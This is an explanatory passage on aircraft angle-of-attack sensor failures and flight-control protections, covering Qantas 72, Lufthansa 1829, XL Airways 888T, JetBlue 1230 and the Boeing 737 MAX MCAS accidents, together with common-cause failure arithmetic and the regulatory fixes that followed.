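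The final safety assessment, completed in November 1992, listed a pitch-down command that the crew could not counteract as a possible effect of a falsely high angle of attack. It rated this effect hazardous, the class below catastrophic. Airbus identified only one cause, two air data units sending similar wrong values at the same time, and calculated its probability as less than 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Airbus told the ATSB that it had also considered spikes from a single unit and concluded that the algorithm could handle them.

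Several things made the mistake easier to make. The supplier's analysis of how its air data units could fail did not include repeated spikes labelled as valid. Airbus knew that spikes happened, but in its experience a flight had very few, if any. The certifying authority would not normally have looked closely at a change of this size, and usually saw only the final design.

Random testing would also have been unlikely to find the flaw. Suppose a tester injects one short spike, then a second, lasting 0.4 seconds, that starts at a random moment in the next ten seconds. The second spike has about a 4% chance of covering the instant when the hold ends. An engineer who had asked what happens if the reading is wrong at that instant could have worked out the answer in a few minutes. But I would not take this as proof of carelessness, because there are a great many such questions to ask about a complex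 control system, and it is much easier to see which one mattered after the accident.

The ATSB accepted the hazardous rating. Other parts of the design made a sudden dive very unlikely close to the ground, where it would be most dangerous. Below 500 feet, the protection acted only if the angle had been too high for 2 seconds, and by then the computers would have rejected a unit whose value stayed wrong. The compensation did not operate at approach speeds. When Airbus simulated the fault just above 500 feet, the aircraft lost less than 100 feet of altitude even if the pilots did nothing.

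One upset in 28 million flight hours is a rate of about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is within the 10⁻⁷ that the rules allow for a hazardous failure. Airbus had set a stricter target of 10⁻⁹. One upset would have been unlikely at that rate, so the design probably missed the target, although one event is too few to estimate by how much.

### The redesign

Airbus first addressed the fault eight days after the accident by telling A330 crews to manually switch off both halves of a unit if its inertial half reported a failure. On Qantas 72, the inertial half had reported its fault but the air data half had not, so the new procedure treated a reported inertial fault as a sign that the air data might also be faulty. Airbus revised the procedure after another Qantas A330 had a similar unit failure in December 2008, this time without a pitch-down.

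The software change took longer. ATSB's *Angle or attack processing algorithm*, the bureau's record of the corrective work, describes a new version that still averages vanes 1 and 2 but no longer has the 1.2-second hold. The new version makes more comparisons among the three values and checks each one for oscillation. It rejects a unit for the rest of the flight if its values keep jumping between right and wrong, even if no single jump lasts a second. All of Qantas's A330s had the interim version by November 2009, and European regulators had certified the permanent one for all but one of the A330 and A340 models by the end of 2011.

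Airbus also checked how the computers handled other flight data. It found some weaknesses against repeated spikes, but none were significant, and all were limited to flights on which one of the three units was already out of action. The A320 and A380 used different algorithms that had no hold, so this type of unit failure would not have affected them much.

### Faults inside the electronics

The wrong values on Qantas 72 arose in the processor of unit 1, which probably combined the value of one measurement with the label of another. It could then send out an altitude, for example, labelled as an angle of attack. The ATSB could not determine the trigger. It found software errors, hardware faults, temperature, vibration and electromagnetic interference each unlikely. A high-energy particle from the atmosphere may have struck a chip, but there was not enough evidence to confirm this.

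The same failure occurred three times in 128 million hours of operation, or about once in 43 million hours. Two of the three failures, in September 2006 and October 2008, happened to the same unit on the same aircraft, so the average greatly understated the risk of flying with that unit. The ATSB thought that a small number of units were probably susceptible to the fault. Switching a unit off and on again restored it to normal, so a susceptible unit could go back into service with no visible sign of a problem.

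On 1 August 2005, three years before Qantas 72, bad data arose in a different way inside a unit on a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777. Flight 124 was climbing out of Perth on autopilot when its nose rose sharply at about 38,000 feet. The aircraft climbed to about 41,000 feet while its speed fell from 270 to 158 knots, and the stall warning went off. The pilots' displays indicated that the aircraft was close to its overspeed limit and its stall limit at the same time. The crew took manual control and returned to Perth, and nobody was hurt.

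The 777 has one main air data inertial reference unit, with spare sensors inside it. The unit has six accelerometers, which measure changes in the aircraft's motion. One accelerometer failed in 2001, and the unit stopped using it. When another failed on flight 124, a software error let the unit use readings from the one that had failed four years earlier. The false accelerations then reached the autopilot and the flight control computers.

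### JetBlue 1230 and the return to older software

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down at 35,000 feet in smooth air. NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes the American investigators' records, puts the altitude loss at about 100 feet. Four flight attendants and 18 passengers suffered minor injuries. The crew diverted to Tampa and landed without further trouble.

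The investigation has focused on the elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which turn commands from the pilots and autopilot into movements of the elevators and ailerons. According to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries*, JetBlue told the FAA that ELAC 2 was faulty. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from France's BEA based on preliminary information, describes 4 to 5 seconds of uncontrolled pitch-down before the autopilot corrected it. The BEA considers it likely that this happened while control was switching from one ELAC to the other.

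The NTSB has not yet determined the cause. Its preliminary account mentions Airbus's concern about the design of the ELAC software only as a possible contributing factor. Neither the NTSB nor the BEA has attributed the pitch-down to an envelope protection, so there are currently no grounds for counting it as a false activation.

Airbus offered a more specific explanation when it announced the software change on 28 November. The company thought that intense solar radiation might have caused the ELAC to malfunction, FLYING's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue* reported. A high-energy particle passing through a chip can flip a stored bit from 0 to 1 or the reverse, which engineers call a single event upset. The effect depends on which bit flips. In an eight-bit number, one flip can turn 2 into 3 or 66.

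The evidence differs for the two parts of the explanation, that a bit flipped and that radiation from the Sun flipped it. In Newser's *Cosmic Ray From Distant Star Suspected in Jet Emergency*, Clive Dyer, a radiation specialist at the University of Surrey, points out that solar activity was normal that day. He suspects a cosmic ray, a particle from outside the solar system. This weakens the case for the Sun as the source, but not the case for a flipped bit. Nobody has published direct evidence of a flipped bit, and such evidence may not exist, since a changed bit leaves no physical damage and disappears when the computer overwrites it.

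Such errors are common enough that designers have to plan for them. *Single event upset*, from the Belgian solar research centre SIDC, cites an estimate of about 60 errors per hour per gigabyte of aircraft memory at the peak of a solar storm in November 2025, after the JetBlue flight. At that rate, a megabyte would have an error about every 17 hours.

Dewi Daniels, an engineer who has worked on safety-critical aircraft software, describes the usual defences in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (2026). Three channels can perform the same calculation, and a voter can discard a result that differs from the other two. Error-correcting memory repairs many flipped bits, but not those in the processor itself. Software can add another defence. On the A380's landing gear system, Daniels and his colleagues stored three copies of each critical value, one with every bit inverted, so that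 the program could detect a damaged copy and restore it from the others.

A software change can therefore make an aircraft more vulnerable to radiation even if its chips stay the same. Daniels guesses that the new ELAC version, L104, added a function that the other channels did not check and that had too little protection of its own. He also argues that an upset so soon after L104's release suggests that flipped bits are fairly common and that most aircraft software copes with them. This is plausible if a flipped bit was the cause, but one incident is weak evidence of how common they are.

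Airbus told operators to replace L104 with the previous version, L103+, and European and American regulators required the change the same day. It potentially affected about 6,000 aircraft, roughly 545 of them in the United States. Going back to L103+ removed whatever L104 had added, so regulators could order it without waiting for investigators to explain what happened on the JetBlue flight.

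## When several sensors fail in the same way

Voting works only if most of the sensors are right. When two of an aircraft's three vanes freeze at similar angles, their readings match each other but not those of the working vane, so the computers keep the frozen pair and reject the good vane. Engineers call this a common-cause failure because one cause, such as ice, makes several supposedly independent sensors fail together.

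The A320 family's elevator aileron computers (ELACs) compare each angle-of-attack value with the average of all three, according to the interim report on Lufthansa flight 1829 by Germany's accident investigation bureau, BFU (2015). If two vanes have frozen at 4.5° and the true angle is 1.5°, the average is 3.5°, which is 1° from each frozen vane's reading and 2° from the working vane's. When two values match, the third always differs from the average by twice as much as they do, so it crosses the rejection threshold first.

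Like the A330's computers, the ELACs use only vanes 1 and 2 in their calculations until they reject one of them. If both freeze, the correct value from vane 3 has no effect on the controls, even before the ELACs reject it.

### Lufthansa 1829

On 5 November 2014, a Lufthansa A321 took off from Bilbao for Munich in rain, with 109 people on board. Eight minutes later, as it climbed through about 19,500 feet in air at −35°C, angle-of-attack vane 1 froze. Vane 2 froze a minute after that. The flight recorder shows constant values of 4.2° and 4.6°, and Airbus used 4.5° for both in its analysis of the flight.

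The pilots had no display of angle of attack, but it affected the speeds for alpha prot and alpha max shown on their speed scale. The captain noticed that the alpha prot band was rising unusually fast, as if the aircraft were nearing its low-speed limit. The co-pilot, who was flying, reduced the rate of climb from 800 to 500 feet per minute so that the aircraft could accelerate.

This would have been the right response to a real loss of margin, since the angle of attack falls as an aircraft speeds up. But the reading was frozen, and the threshold, alpha prot, decreases as Mach number rises. At Mach 0.675, alpha prot was down to 4.2°, 0.3° below the frozen value. The autopilot stayed engaged because it disconnects only when the angle-of-attack reading is 1° above alpha prot. At 08:03:52 the co-pilot disconnected it to lower the nose slightly by hand, and the protection engaged at once.

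Over 15 seconds the co-pilot pulled the stick back to three-quarters of its travel, but the nose kept dropping, from 4.5° above the horizon to 3.5° below it, and the rate of descent reached 4,000 feet per minute. About 45 seconds after disconnecting the autopilot, he said the aircraft was hardly responding. The captain took over and pulled fully back, and the aircraft levelled off at about 27,000 feet. Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Airbus A321-231 D-AIDP, Wednesday 5 November 2014* gives the height loss as about 4,000 feet. The computers rejected air data unit 3, the only one with a working vane, 62 seconds after the protection engaged.

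The formula for the stick in the protected range helps to explain why the co-pilot's pull did so little. At Mach 0.675 alpha max was 5.8°, so the stick position that commanded exactly the frozen 4.5° was

s = (4.5 − 4.2) / (5.8 − 4.2) ≈ 0.19

or about a fifth of the way back. With the stick any further forward, the computers kept lowering the nose. As the aircraft gained speed in the descent, both thresholds fell and this balance point moved further back. At Mach 0.79 the captain needed about two-thirds back stick to fly level. If the thresholds were still 1.6° apart, alpha prot was then about 3.4° and alpha max about 5.0°. Three-quarters back stick would have commanded 4.6°, barely above the frozen reading.

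These figures are rough because the real software contains other terms. But if the aircraft had accelerated until alpha max was below 4.5°, even full back stick would not have stopped the nose from dropping. The European regulator, EASA, described this as the worst case when it ordered airlines to act.

The BFU watched the manufacturer examine all three vanes and found no dirt, damage or defect that could have blocked them. That is to be expected if ice was the cause, because it would have melted before the examination. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Airplanes* (2015) attributes the jam to water that froze under a part of the vane called the slinger. The rain at take-off and the simultaneous failures fit that explanation, although nobody saw the ice.

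### Why switching off air data units restored control

Once the aircraft was level, the crew could not find a procedure for what had happened. They compared pitch and thrust with the values in their handbook and confirmed that the airspeed was right. The autopilot would not engage, the tailplane would not trim further nose-up, and the captain had to hold the stick more than halfway back. Resetting two of the flight computers changed nothing.

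At 08:11 the aircraft automatically sent its three angle-of-attack values to the airline's technicians. A fault message on board referred to vane 3, and the technicians first suggested switching off unit 3 if necessary. The crew switched it off, saw no change and switched it back on. At 08:52 the technicians wrote that vanes 1 and 2 might have frozen and suggested switching off units 1 and 2. Five minutes later they added that switching off unit 2 alone might be enough.

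The crew switched off unit 2 at 08:59. The computers had already rejected unit 3, so they now had only one source of air data, and the system dropped to alternate law, which disabled the high angle-of-attack protection. The captain could release the stick, which a pilot had been holding back for almost an hour, and the autopilot and automatic trim worked again. The computers still had no correct angle of attack, but the protection no longer lowered the nose in response to the faulty values.

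Airbus turned this into an emergency procedure, which EASA made mandatory for the whole A320 family on 9 December 2014. The FAA did the same a day later. The crew must keep one air data unit on and switch off the other two if any of these things happens:

- The speed is above the lowest selectable speed, but the nose keeps dropping and back stick cannot stop it.
- The red alpha max strip on the speed scale completely covers the alpha prot strip in steady, wings-level flight.
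- The alpha prot strip moves rapidly by more than 30 knots during a manoeuvre, with the autopilot on and the speed brakes retracted.

If one unit was already out of action before departure, the crew switches off only one more. The pilots do not have to work out which vane is right, which took the technicians on the ground about 40 minutes. They can switch off any two units, because the purpose is to leave normal law. The unit that stays on may have a frozen vane, so the FAA warns that the strip showing the stall warning speed may be wrong. It suggests using the flight path vector, a symbol that shows where the aircraft is going. The difference between pitch and flight path gives the crew a rough angle of attack that does not come from the vanes.

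Airbus described the procedure as provisional, and EASA's *AD 2015-0135R3* (2018) sets out the permanent changes. The Lufthansa aircraft had vanes from UTC Aerospace Systems (UTAS). These and some older French vanes appeared more susceptible to bad weather than the latest Thales vane, which was designed to cope better with heavy rain. Airlines had to fit Thales vanes in the captain's and first officer's positions, with deadlines of 4 to 22 months from June 2015.

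The second change was to the software. In March 2016, FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Airplanes* (2016) proposed requiring ELAC version L97+, which improves the detection of blocked vanes, including several at once, at an estimated cost of $7,485 per aircraft. On modified aircraft, a crew that used the emergency procedure by mistake would increase its workload and reduce its control of the aircraft, so EASA's *AD 2019-0309* (2019) required airlines to remove the procedure from those aircraft's manuals.

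### XL Airways 888T

Six years earlier, two vanes on an A320 had frozen at almost the same angles, with the opposite effect. XL Airways Germany was returning the aircraft to its owner, Air New Zealand, and the lease required a flight to check the aircraft's systems. The A320 took off from Perpignan on 27 November 2008 with seven people on board: two XL Airways pilots, a pilot and three engineers from Air New Zealand, and an engineer from New Zealand's aviation authority.

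Three days before the flight, workers rinsed dust off the aircraft with water, probably at high pressure. Under the maintenance manual, they should have taped over the gaps around the vanes first. According to Flight Safety Foundation's account of the BEA's final report, they probably did not do this properly, and water entered at least two of the three sensors. The external vanes are heated, but the insides of the sensor bodies are not. Soon after the aircraft reached 32,000 feet, the water froze on the internal bearings and locked vane 1 at 4.2° and vane 2 at 3.7°. BEA's *Information Sheet I* confirms that neither moved again during the flight.

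One item on the checklist was to slow the aircraft until the high angle-of-attack protection engaged. The Airbus manual for such checks required good visibility, a height of at least 10,000 feet and a briefing on the minimum speeds for the aircraft's weight. An air traffic controller had already refused to allow test manoeuvres in his airspace, so the crew was doing the checks when it could. The captain postponed this one, then decided to do it as the aircraft descended towards Perpignan and came out of cloud. When he asked for the speeds, the Air New Zealand pilot told him just to come back to alpha floor activation, the point where the computers add full thrust.

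The check began at about 4,000 feet over the sea. The captain pulled the stick fully back and waited for the protection to activate. It never did, because the computers were still using an angle of attack of about 4°, below the A320's alpha prot threshold of about 12° in landing configuration.

Because the protection had not engaged, the automatic trim kept moving the tailplane as the aircraft slowed, until it reached its nose-up stop. Vane 3, the only one still working, triggered the stall warning at 99 knots. The captain applied full thrust and pushed the stick forward. The aircraft rolled as far as 97° and pitched as high as 52°. Its airspeed readings then disagreed so much that the computers treated all three air data units as failed and switched to direct law.

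In direct law there is no automatic trim. A message to trim by hand appeared, but the pilots did not do so, and the tailplane stayed at its stop. Thrust from the engines, which hang below the wing, pushed the nose up further. The force on the tailplane increased with speed, and even full forward stick could not overcome the combined effect. The aircraft hit the sea 62 seconds after the first stall warning, and nobody survived.

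Vane 1 had frozen at 4.2° on both flights. Lufthansa 1829 was flying fast at high altitude, where the protection threshold (alpha prot) was 4.2°, and the two frozen vanes triggered the protection. On the other flight, at low speed over the Mediterranean, the same reading was about 8° below the threshold. A frozen vane can therefore cause a false activation at high speed and a missed activation at low speed on the same flight.

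### The crew, the test and the aircraft

According to the BEA's statement of cause, which the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives reproduces, the crew lost control after an improvised demonstration of the protection, which could not engage because the vanes were blocked. The crew did not know about the blockage, but they also ignored the speeds in their programme of checks and so did not stop the demonstration before the stall. The BEA lists the low height and the crew's handling of the pitch-up as contributing factors. It also mentions poor coordination, possible fatigue and the rinsing.

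The conduct of the check matters so much because its purpose was to find out whether the protection worked, so the crew needed a way of stopping safely if it did not. The Airbus manual told them to plan for that, and they could have used the minimum speeds to decide when to stop. Those speeds were based on the aircraft's weight and configuration, not on data from the vanes, so they would have been right even with all three vanes frozen. If the crew had carried out the check above 10,000 feet and abandoned it at the right speed, they would have discovered a dangerous hidden fault and had time to recover.

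Airbus published no guidance for airlines on check flights, so Air New Zealand had built its own list of checks from a manual meant for Airbus's test pilots. Neither XL Airways pilot had training in check flights, and the Air New Zealand pilot had never flown one. The crew got no warning that the vanes had frozen. The aircraft then changed control law during a violent upset. They had seconds to notice a displayed text message and use a trim wheel that normal law never requires.

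The BEA recommended that EASA study how aircraft alert crews to changes of control law, and that it improve training in recovering from an approaching stall. The crew's decisions seem to be the main reason the fault killed seven people that afternoon, but they do not explain why the fault existed or stayed hidden. On an ordinary passenger flight with the same frozen vanes, the pilots would have had no stall protection and no reason to suspect that it was missing.

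### The arithmetic of a common cause

The risk of a wrong majority depends much more on what the sensors have in common than on how often each one fails. The earlier example of two channels, each failing once in 100,000 hours (a rate λ of 10⁻⁵ per hour), extends to three vanes, which form three pairs. If they fail independently, the probability that some pair fails in the same hour is

3λ² = 3 × 10⁻¹⁰

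or 3 in 10 billion, which meets the 10⁻⁹ target. Reliability engineers call the share of failures with a common cause β. With the same 1% as before, it adds

βλ = 0.01 × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁷

or 1 in 10 million, which is more than 300 times the independent figure.

| Design | Independent pairs | Common cause | Total per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shared causes | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 1% shared causes | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁷ | about 10⁻⁷ |
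| 1% shared causes, vanes ten times as reliable | 3 × 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁸ | about 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.1% shared causes, original vanes | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁸ | about 10⁻⁸ |

Making each vane ten times as reliable cuts the independent part by a factor of 100 but the common part by only 10. Adding a fourth identical vane does not protect against a cause that affects them all. To stay below 10⁻⁹ with the original vanes, β would have to be under 7 × 10⁻⁵, or about one shared failure in every 14,000 failures.

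In 1992, Airbus gave a figure of less than 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for two air data units on the A330 or A340 sending similar wrong values at once. At failure rates anywhere near those above, that figure is possible only if the units fail almost independently. That assumption is hard to justify for vanes of the same make, which fly through the same rain and go through the same maintenance.

Shared causes of failure can also appear after certification. Machining oil left inside some vanes at the factory could make them give wrong values, according to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Airplanes* (2016), a December proposal on vane replacement. EASA introduced another shared cause when it ordered airlines to replace the flat plates at the base of the vanes with cone-shaped ones, to protect the vanes from ice crystals. Afterwards, an A330 with the new plates had all its vanes blocked during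 a climb, as EASA's *AD 2012-0236R1* describes. EASA then had airlines go back to flat plates on the A320 family.

The A330 blockage involved a part that did not exist in 1992, which shows that Airbus's original figure applied only to the parts and procedures it knew about at the time. Because this is a single case and the part was new, it does not show that the figure was wrong.

Voting is still useful. In the same example, single-vane failures occur at a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, about 300 times as often as wrong majorities, and voting handles nearly all of them correctly. If the computers switched off the protection whenever one vane disagreed, they would avoid some false activations but leave crews without protection far more often.

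### Failures that stay hidden

An angle-of-attack vane that breaks off or jumps to an implausible value is easy to notice. One that freezes in steady flight is harder to notice because its reading stays correct for as long as the flight stays steady. Christian Raab and Nicolas Fezans of the German Aerospace Center point out in *Measuring the Angle of Attack* that the sensors then show no significant disagreement until the aircraft changes speed or altitude.

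The disagreement appears when the true angle of attack changes, which is also when the protection may be needed. Two good vanes can outvote a frozen one, but if two have frozen, the manoeuvre makes the good vane look faulty. On XL Airways 888T the fault stayed hidden for more than half an hour, through a climb to 39,000 feet, a descent and several other checks. The lack of protection did not matter until the last check because nothing before it had brought the angle of attack near a stall.

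Hidden failures also undermine the sum for independent faults. The figure of 3λ² assumes that both vanes fail in the same hour. If a failed vane stays in use until an inspection every T hours, a second failure has much longer to join it, and the rate becomes roughly

3λ²T

With T at 4 hours, about the length of a medium flight, the result is 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, already over the target. With T at 100 hours, it is 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. Common-cause failures add to both figures.

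The FAA's 2024 rule, *System Safety Assessments*, addresses the time that failures stay hidden. If a latent failure could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic outcome, the manufacturer must eliminate it where practical and otherwise shorten the time it can go unnoticed. The rule is stricter if two failures together would be catastrophic and either could stay hidden for more than one flight. The manufacturer then has to show that:

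- adding more redundancy is impractical;
- once the hidden failure exists, the remaining failures needed for a catastrophe are rare, at about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour or less;
- the hidden failure has a probability of no more than 1 in 1,000.

The stricter conditions would probably not have caught the faults on these two flights. If a vane freezes in the climb and thaws in the descent, the failure stays hidden for only one flight. Water left by rinsing can remain inside a sensor for days, but the vane works normally until the water freezes, so an engineer might not count the water as a failure before then. The general duty to shorten the time a failure stays hidden fits these cases better. A vane in flight should move slightly all the time, so software can treat a perfectly constant reading as suspicious even if another vane gives the same reading. After Lufthansa 1829, several parties searched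 stored flight data for such constant readings to see how often vanes had stuck before. The BFU noted that their methods differed and that it did not fully know how the methods worked.

### Different sensors and what they cost

The usual remedy for common causes is dissimilarity, measuring the same quantity with sensors of different designs. Besides vanes, Raab and Fezans mention probes that measure angle of attack from the pressure difference between their upper and lower sides. These probes have no bearing that can freeze, but ice can still block their openings, as it blocked three pitot probes at once on Air France 447. Using different designs reduces β, but not to zero, because all external sensors fly through the same weather and the same workers may wash them all.

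The number of different sensor designs also matters. EASA let airlines keep a UTAS vane in the standby position beside two Thales vanes. This makes it less likely that all three will freeze together, and a third vane that still works can at least trigger a stall warning, as it did on XL Airways 888T. But if both Thales vanes froze, they would outvote the UTAS vane. To tolerate the failure of any one design, the system needs either three different designs or a better method than majority voting for choosing between sensors.

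Using three sensor designs requires three sets of tests, spare parts and maintenance instructions, and each set adds chances for mistakes. Different kinds of sensors also disagree more when they are working correctly, because they respond differently to gusts, sideslip and rapid pitching. The computers need wider thresholds or longer delays to avoid rejecting good sensors, so a faulty sensor can affect the system for longer. Calculating angle of attack from instruments inside the aircraft avoids some of these problems, because it needs no new sensor in the airstream.

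## The Boeing 737 MAX: a control function driven by one sensor

On Lufthansa 1829 and XL Airways 888T, the flight computers rejected a working vane because two frozen ones agreed. The Boeing 737 MAX had two vanes, but a control function called MCAS used only one of them on any given flight and did not compare their readings. When that vane read too high, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. This happened on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The two accidents killed 346 people.

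### Why Boeing added MCAS

The 737 MAX is an update of the 737 Next Generation with larger engines, which Boeing had to mount higher and further forward. At a high angle of attack, the engines and their housings tend to push the nose up, so the pilot needs less force on the control column to raise it further, close to a stall and in tight turns. The FAA (2020), in its review of the aircraft's return to service, explains that this force was lower than its rules allow. Airliners rarely fly in these conditions, but the rules still apply.

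After making some aerodynamic changes, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). On a 737 the whole tailplane, which Boeing calls the horizontal stabiliser, can tilt, while the elevators hinged to its rear edge follow the control column. When the angle of attack is high, MCAS tilts the tailplane to lower the nose. The pilot then has to pull harder to keep the nose up, so the column feels much as it did on the older aircraft.

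Boeing wanted 737 pilots to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training, and it left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, reported in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that an early draft of the manual described MCAS. Because Boeing removed the description, the FAA board that decides what training pilots need was not fully aware of the function.

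### How the original version worked

MCAS activated when the autopilot was off, the flaps were fully retracted and the measured angle of attack was above a threshold that varied with Mach number. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the final report on Lion Air 610 by Indonesia's accident investigators, explains that only one of the 737 MAX's two flight control computers, the one acting as master, ran MCAS. The left computer was master after the aircraft powered up, and the two then alternated from flight to flight. Each computer used the angle-of-attack vane on its own side and did not compare its reading with that of the other vane.

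Once active, MCAS moved the tailplane at 0.27° per second. The size of the movement depended on Mach number and angle of attack, up to 2.5° at low speed, so a full activation took

2.5 / 0.27 ≈ 9.3 seconds

If the angle of attack really was high, it fell as the pilot finished the manoeuvre, and MCAS moved the tailplane back to where it had been.

The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with electric trim switches on the control wheel. They could also cut all power to the trim motor with two switches between the seats, and then turn a wheel by hand to move the tailplane. On older 737s, pulling the column back also interrupts any automatic trim in the opposite direction. MCAS has to work while the pilot is pulling, so on the MAX Boeing disabled this interruption whenever MCAS was active.

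The most dangerous feature of MCAS was its reset. When a pilot released the trim switch, MCAS treated the earlier activation as finished. If the measured angle was still above the threshold five seconds later, MCAS moved the tailplane by the full amount again, from its current position. According to KNKT, Boeing assumed that a pilot who used the switch would fully retrim the aircraft. However, even a brief press of the switch reset MCAS.

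MCAS had a limit on its authority, the u_max of the general rule, for each activation but none for the total. If activation i moves the tailplane by m_i degrees nose-down and the pilot then takes back p_i degrees, the trim position after n activations is

T = T₀ − Σ(m_i − p_i)

On the 737's trim scale, one unit is one degree and zero is the full nose-down stop. Starting from 6.1 units, as on Lion Air 610, three full MCAS activations would move the stabilizer to that stop if the pilots only tapped the trim switch between activations. If the pilots never touched the switch, a false reading that stayed high would cause only one activation.

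### How MCAS gained authority

Boeing first designed MCAS for the high-speed wind-up turn, in which a test pilot tightens a turn until the wing is near its limit. This version activated only when a high angle of attack coincided with an unusually high load factor, and it could move the tailplane by only about 0.6°.

Test pilots then found that the MAX also handled poorly near a stall at low speed. According to NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing decided in March 2016 to revise MCAS to address this. A slow approach to a stall happens at about 1 g, so a high load factor could no longer be a condition for MCAS to activate. The tailplane also had to move further, because the force produced by a given movement grows with the square of the speed. At half the speed, the tailplane must move four times as far for the same effect.

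Both changes made a faulty vane more dangerous. The original version acted only if the vane and the accelerometers inside the aircraft, which measure load factor, agreed, so a falsely high vane reading in ordinary flight would not have triggered it. The larger movement was meant for slow flight, but a false reading can occur at any speed. Lion Air 610 was flying at about 250 knots when MCAS first activated and moved the tailplane 2.3°. That movement produces almost three times as much force at 250 knots as at 150 knots.

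In its covering letter, the JATR says MCAS grew from "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system". The panel found that Boeing had not consistently updated its safety documents to reflect this change, or properly reviewed the assumptions in them. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees acting on its behalf. The panel concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work independently, though it did not object to delegation itself.

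### Lion Air 610 and the flight before it

The Lion Air aircraft first had a less dangerous fault. From 26 October 2018, airspeed and altitude sometimes disappeared from the captain's display because the left vane's internal wiring had an intermittent break that depended on temperature. The air data unit detected the broken circuit and labelled the data invalid, so the display showed a warning flag instead of a wrong number.

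On 28 October an engineer in Denpasar replaced the vane with a used one that a repair shop in Florida had overhauled a year earlier. The shop had miscalibrated it, and it read about 21° too high. Its wiring was sound, so the air data unit labelled its values valid. The engineer did not have the recommended test equipment and used an alternative check, moving the vane by hand and reading the angles on a computer. He did not record the readings. The KNKT could not establish that he had done the check properly, and photographs he supplied as evidence showed a different aircraft.

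The aircraft flew to Jakarta that evening with the new vane. The captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, started at take-off and continued for the whole flight. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS trimmed the nose down for 10 seconds. The pilots trimmed back several times before they realised that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain cut power to the trim motor, restored it, and cut it again when the problem returned. The crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. An off-duty pilot was also in the cockpit, which gave the crew an extra observer.

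The crew reported conflicting airspeed readings, conflicting altitude readings and a warning light for the system that controls column forces in the aircraft's log. They did not mention the stick shaker or the trim in the entry. Engineers in Jakarta flushed the pressure lines, cleaned an electrical connector and released the aircraft.

Lion Air 610 took off the next morning with 189 people on board. The captain's stick shaker started as the nose wheel left the ground. His display showed 164 knots and the first officer's showed 173, and their altitude readings also differed. About two minutes into the flight the flaps finished retracting, and MCAS moved the trim from 6.1 to 3.8 units in 10 seconds. The captain trimmed back and asked for the flaps to be extended again, and extending them disabled MCAS. At that point the left vane read 18° and the right one −3°.

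A little over two minutes later the crew retracted the flaps again, with no recorded discussion, and MCAS resumed. It activated 21 times in the next five and a quarter minutes, and each time the pilots trimmed the nose back up. In one case, holding the trim switch for eight seconds raised the trim from 4.67 to 6.27 units, or 0.2° per second, which is slower than MCAS moved it. At that rate, if the captain interrupted an activation after 5 seconds, he needed about 7 seconds to undo it, and MCAS began again 5 seconds later. This gives a cycle of about 17 seconds, close to the recorded 15 or 16.

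Meanwhile, the first officer took about a minute to find the checklist for unreliable airspeed, then began reading it out. The checklist did not cover the trim. At 23:30:48 UTC the captain asked the first officer to take over the controls. The KNKT timeline shows no remark about the trimming that had kept the aircraft level. The trim was at 5.4 units when the next activation began.

| Start of activation (UTC) | Length | Trim position afterwards | First officer's pull on the column |
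|---|---|---|---|
| 23:31:00 | 8 s | 3.4 units | not given |
| 23:31:15 | 3 s | 2.9 units | 65 lb (29 kg) |
| 23:31:27 | 8 s | 1.3 units | 82 lb (37 kg) |
| 23:31:43 | 4 s | 0.3 units | 93 lb (42 kg) |

Between these activations, the first officer trimmed nose-up for only a few seconds at a time. By the end, the tailplane was almost at its stop, and the elevators could not compensate for it, even with the control column pulled back. The aircraft was descending at more than 10,000 feet per minute when the recording stopped at 23:31:54.

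### Ethiopian 302

Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA told crews in an emergency directive to treat repeated nose-down trim as a runaway stabiliser, the existing name for a tailplane that moves when it should not, and to cut power to the trim motor. The FAA took some reassurance from the flight to Jakarta and concluded that an average crew with no knowledge of MCAS could work out the fault and deal with it.

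Ethiopian 302 took off from Addis Ababa with 157 people on board. Shortly after lift-off, according to the NTSB, the left vane's reading jumped to 74.5°, while the right vane's was 15.3°. The captain's stick shaker started, his airspeed and altitude readings became too low, and a general warning light came on. After the crew retracted the flaps, with the autopilot off, MCAS trimmed the nose down for 9 seconds. The captain reversed only part of this movement. Five seconds after he stopped, MCAS activated again. He fully reversed the second movement, but the aircraft was still out of trim because he had not fully reversed the first.

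The crew then discussed the cut-out switches and apparently used them, as the directive required. This stopped MCAS, but it also disabled the electric trim while the tailplane was still pushing the nose down. The captain had to keep pulling back on the control column. The first officer tried to turn the trim wheel by hand and said it was not working. The engines were still at take-off thrust, and the increasing speed raised the load on the tailplane and made the wheel harder to turn.

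About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder shows two brief nose-up inputs from the electric trim switches, so the power was probably back on. Five seconds later MCAS activated for the last time and the aircraft began to dive.

Ethiopia's final report, published in December 2022, attributed the vane failure to electrical faults dating from the aircraft's production. The NTSB disagreed in its published comments. It thought a bird or other object had struck the vane and broken it off, which would explain both the sudden jump and the failure of the vane's heater, recorded at about the same time. The Ethiopian investigators had found no trace of a bird, but the NTSB's explanation seems more likely given the recorded data. A production fault could affect many other aircraft, but the cause matters less for judging MCAS, which should have been able to tolerate either kind of failure.

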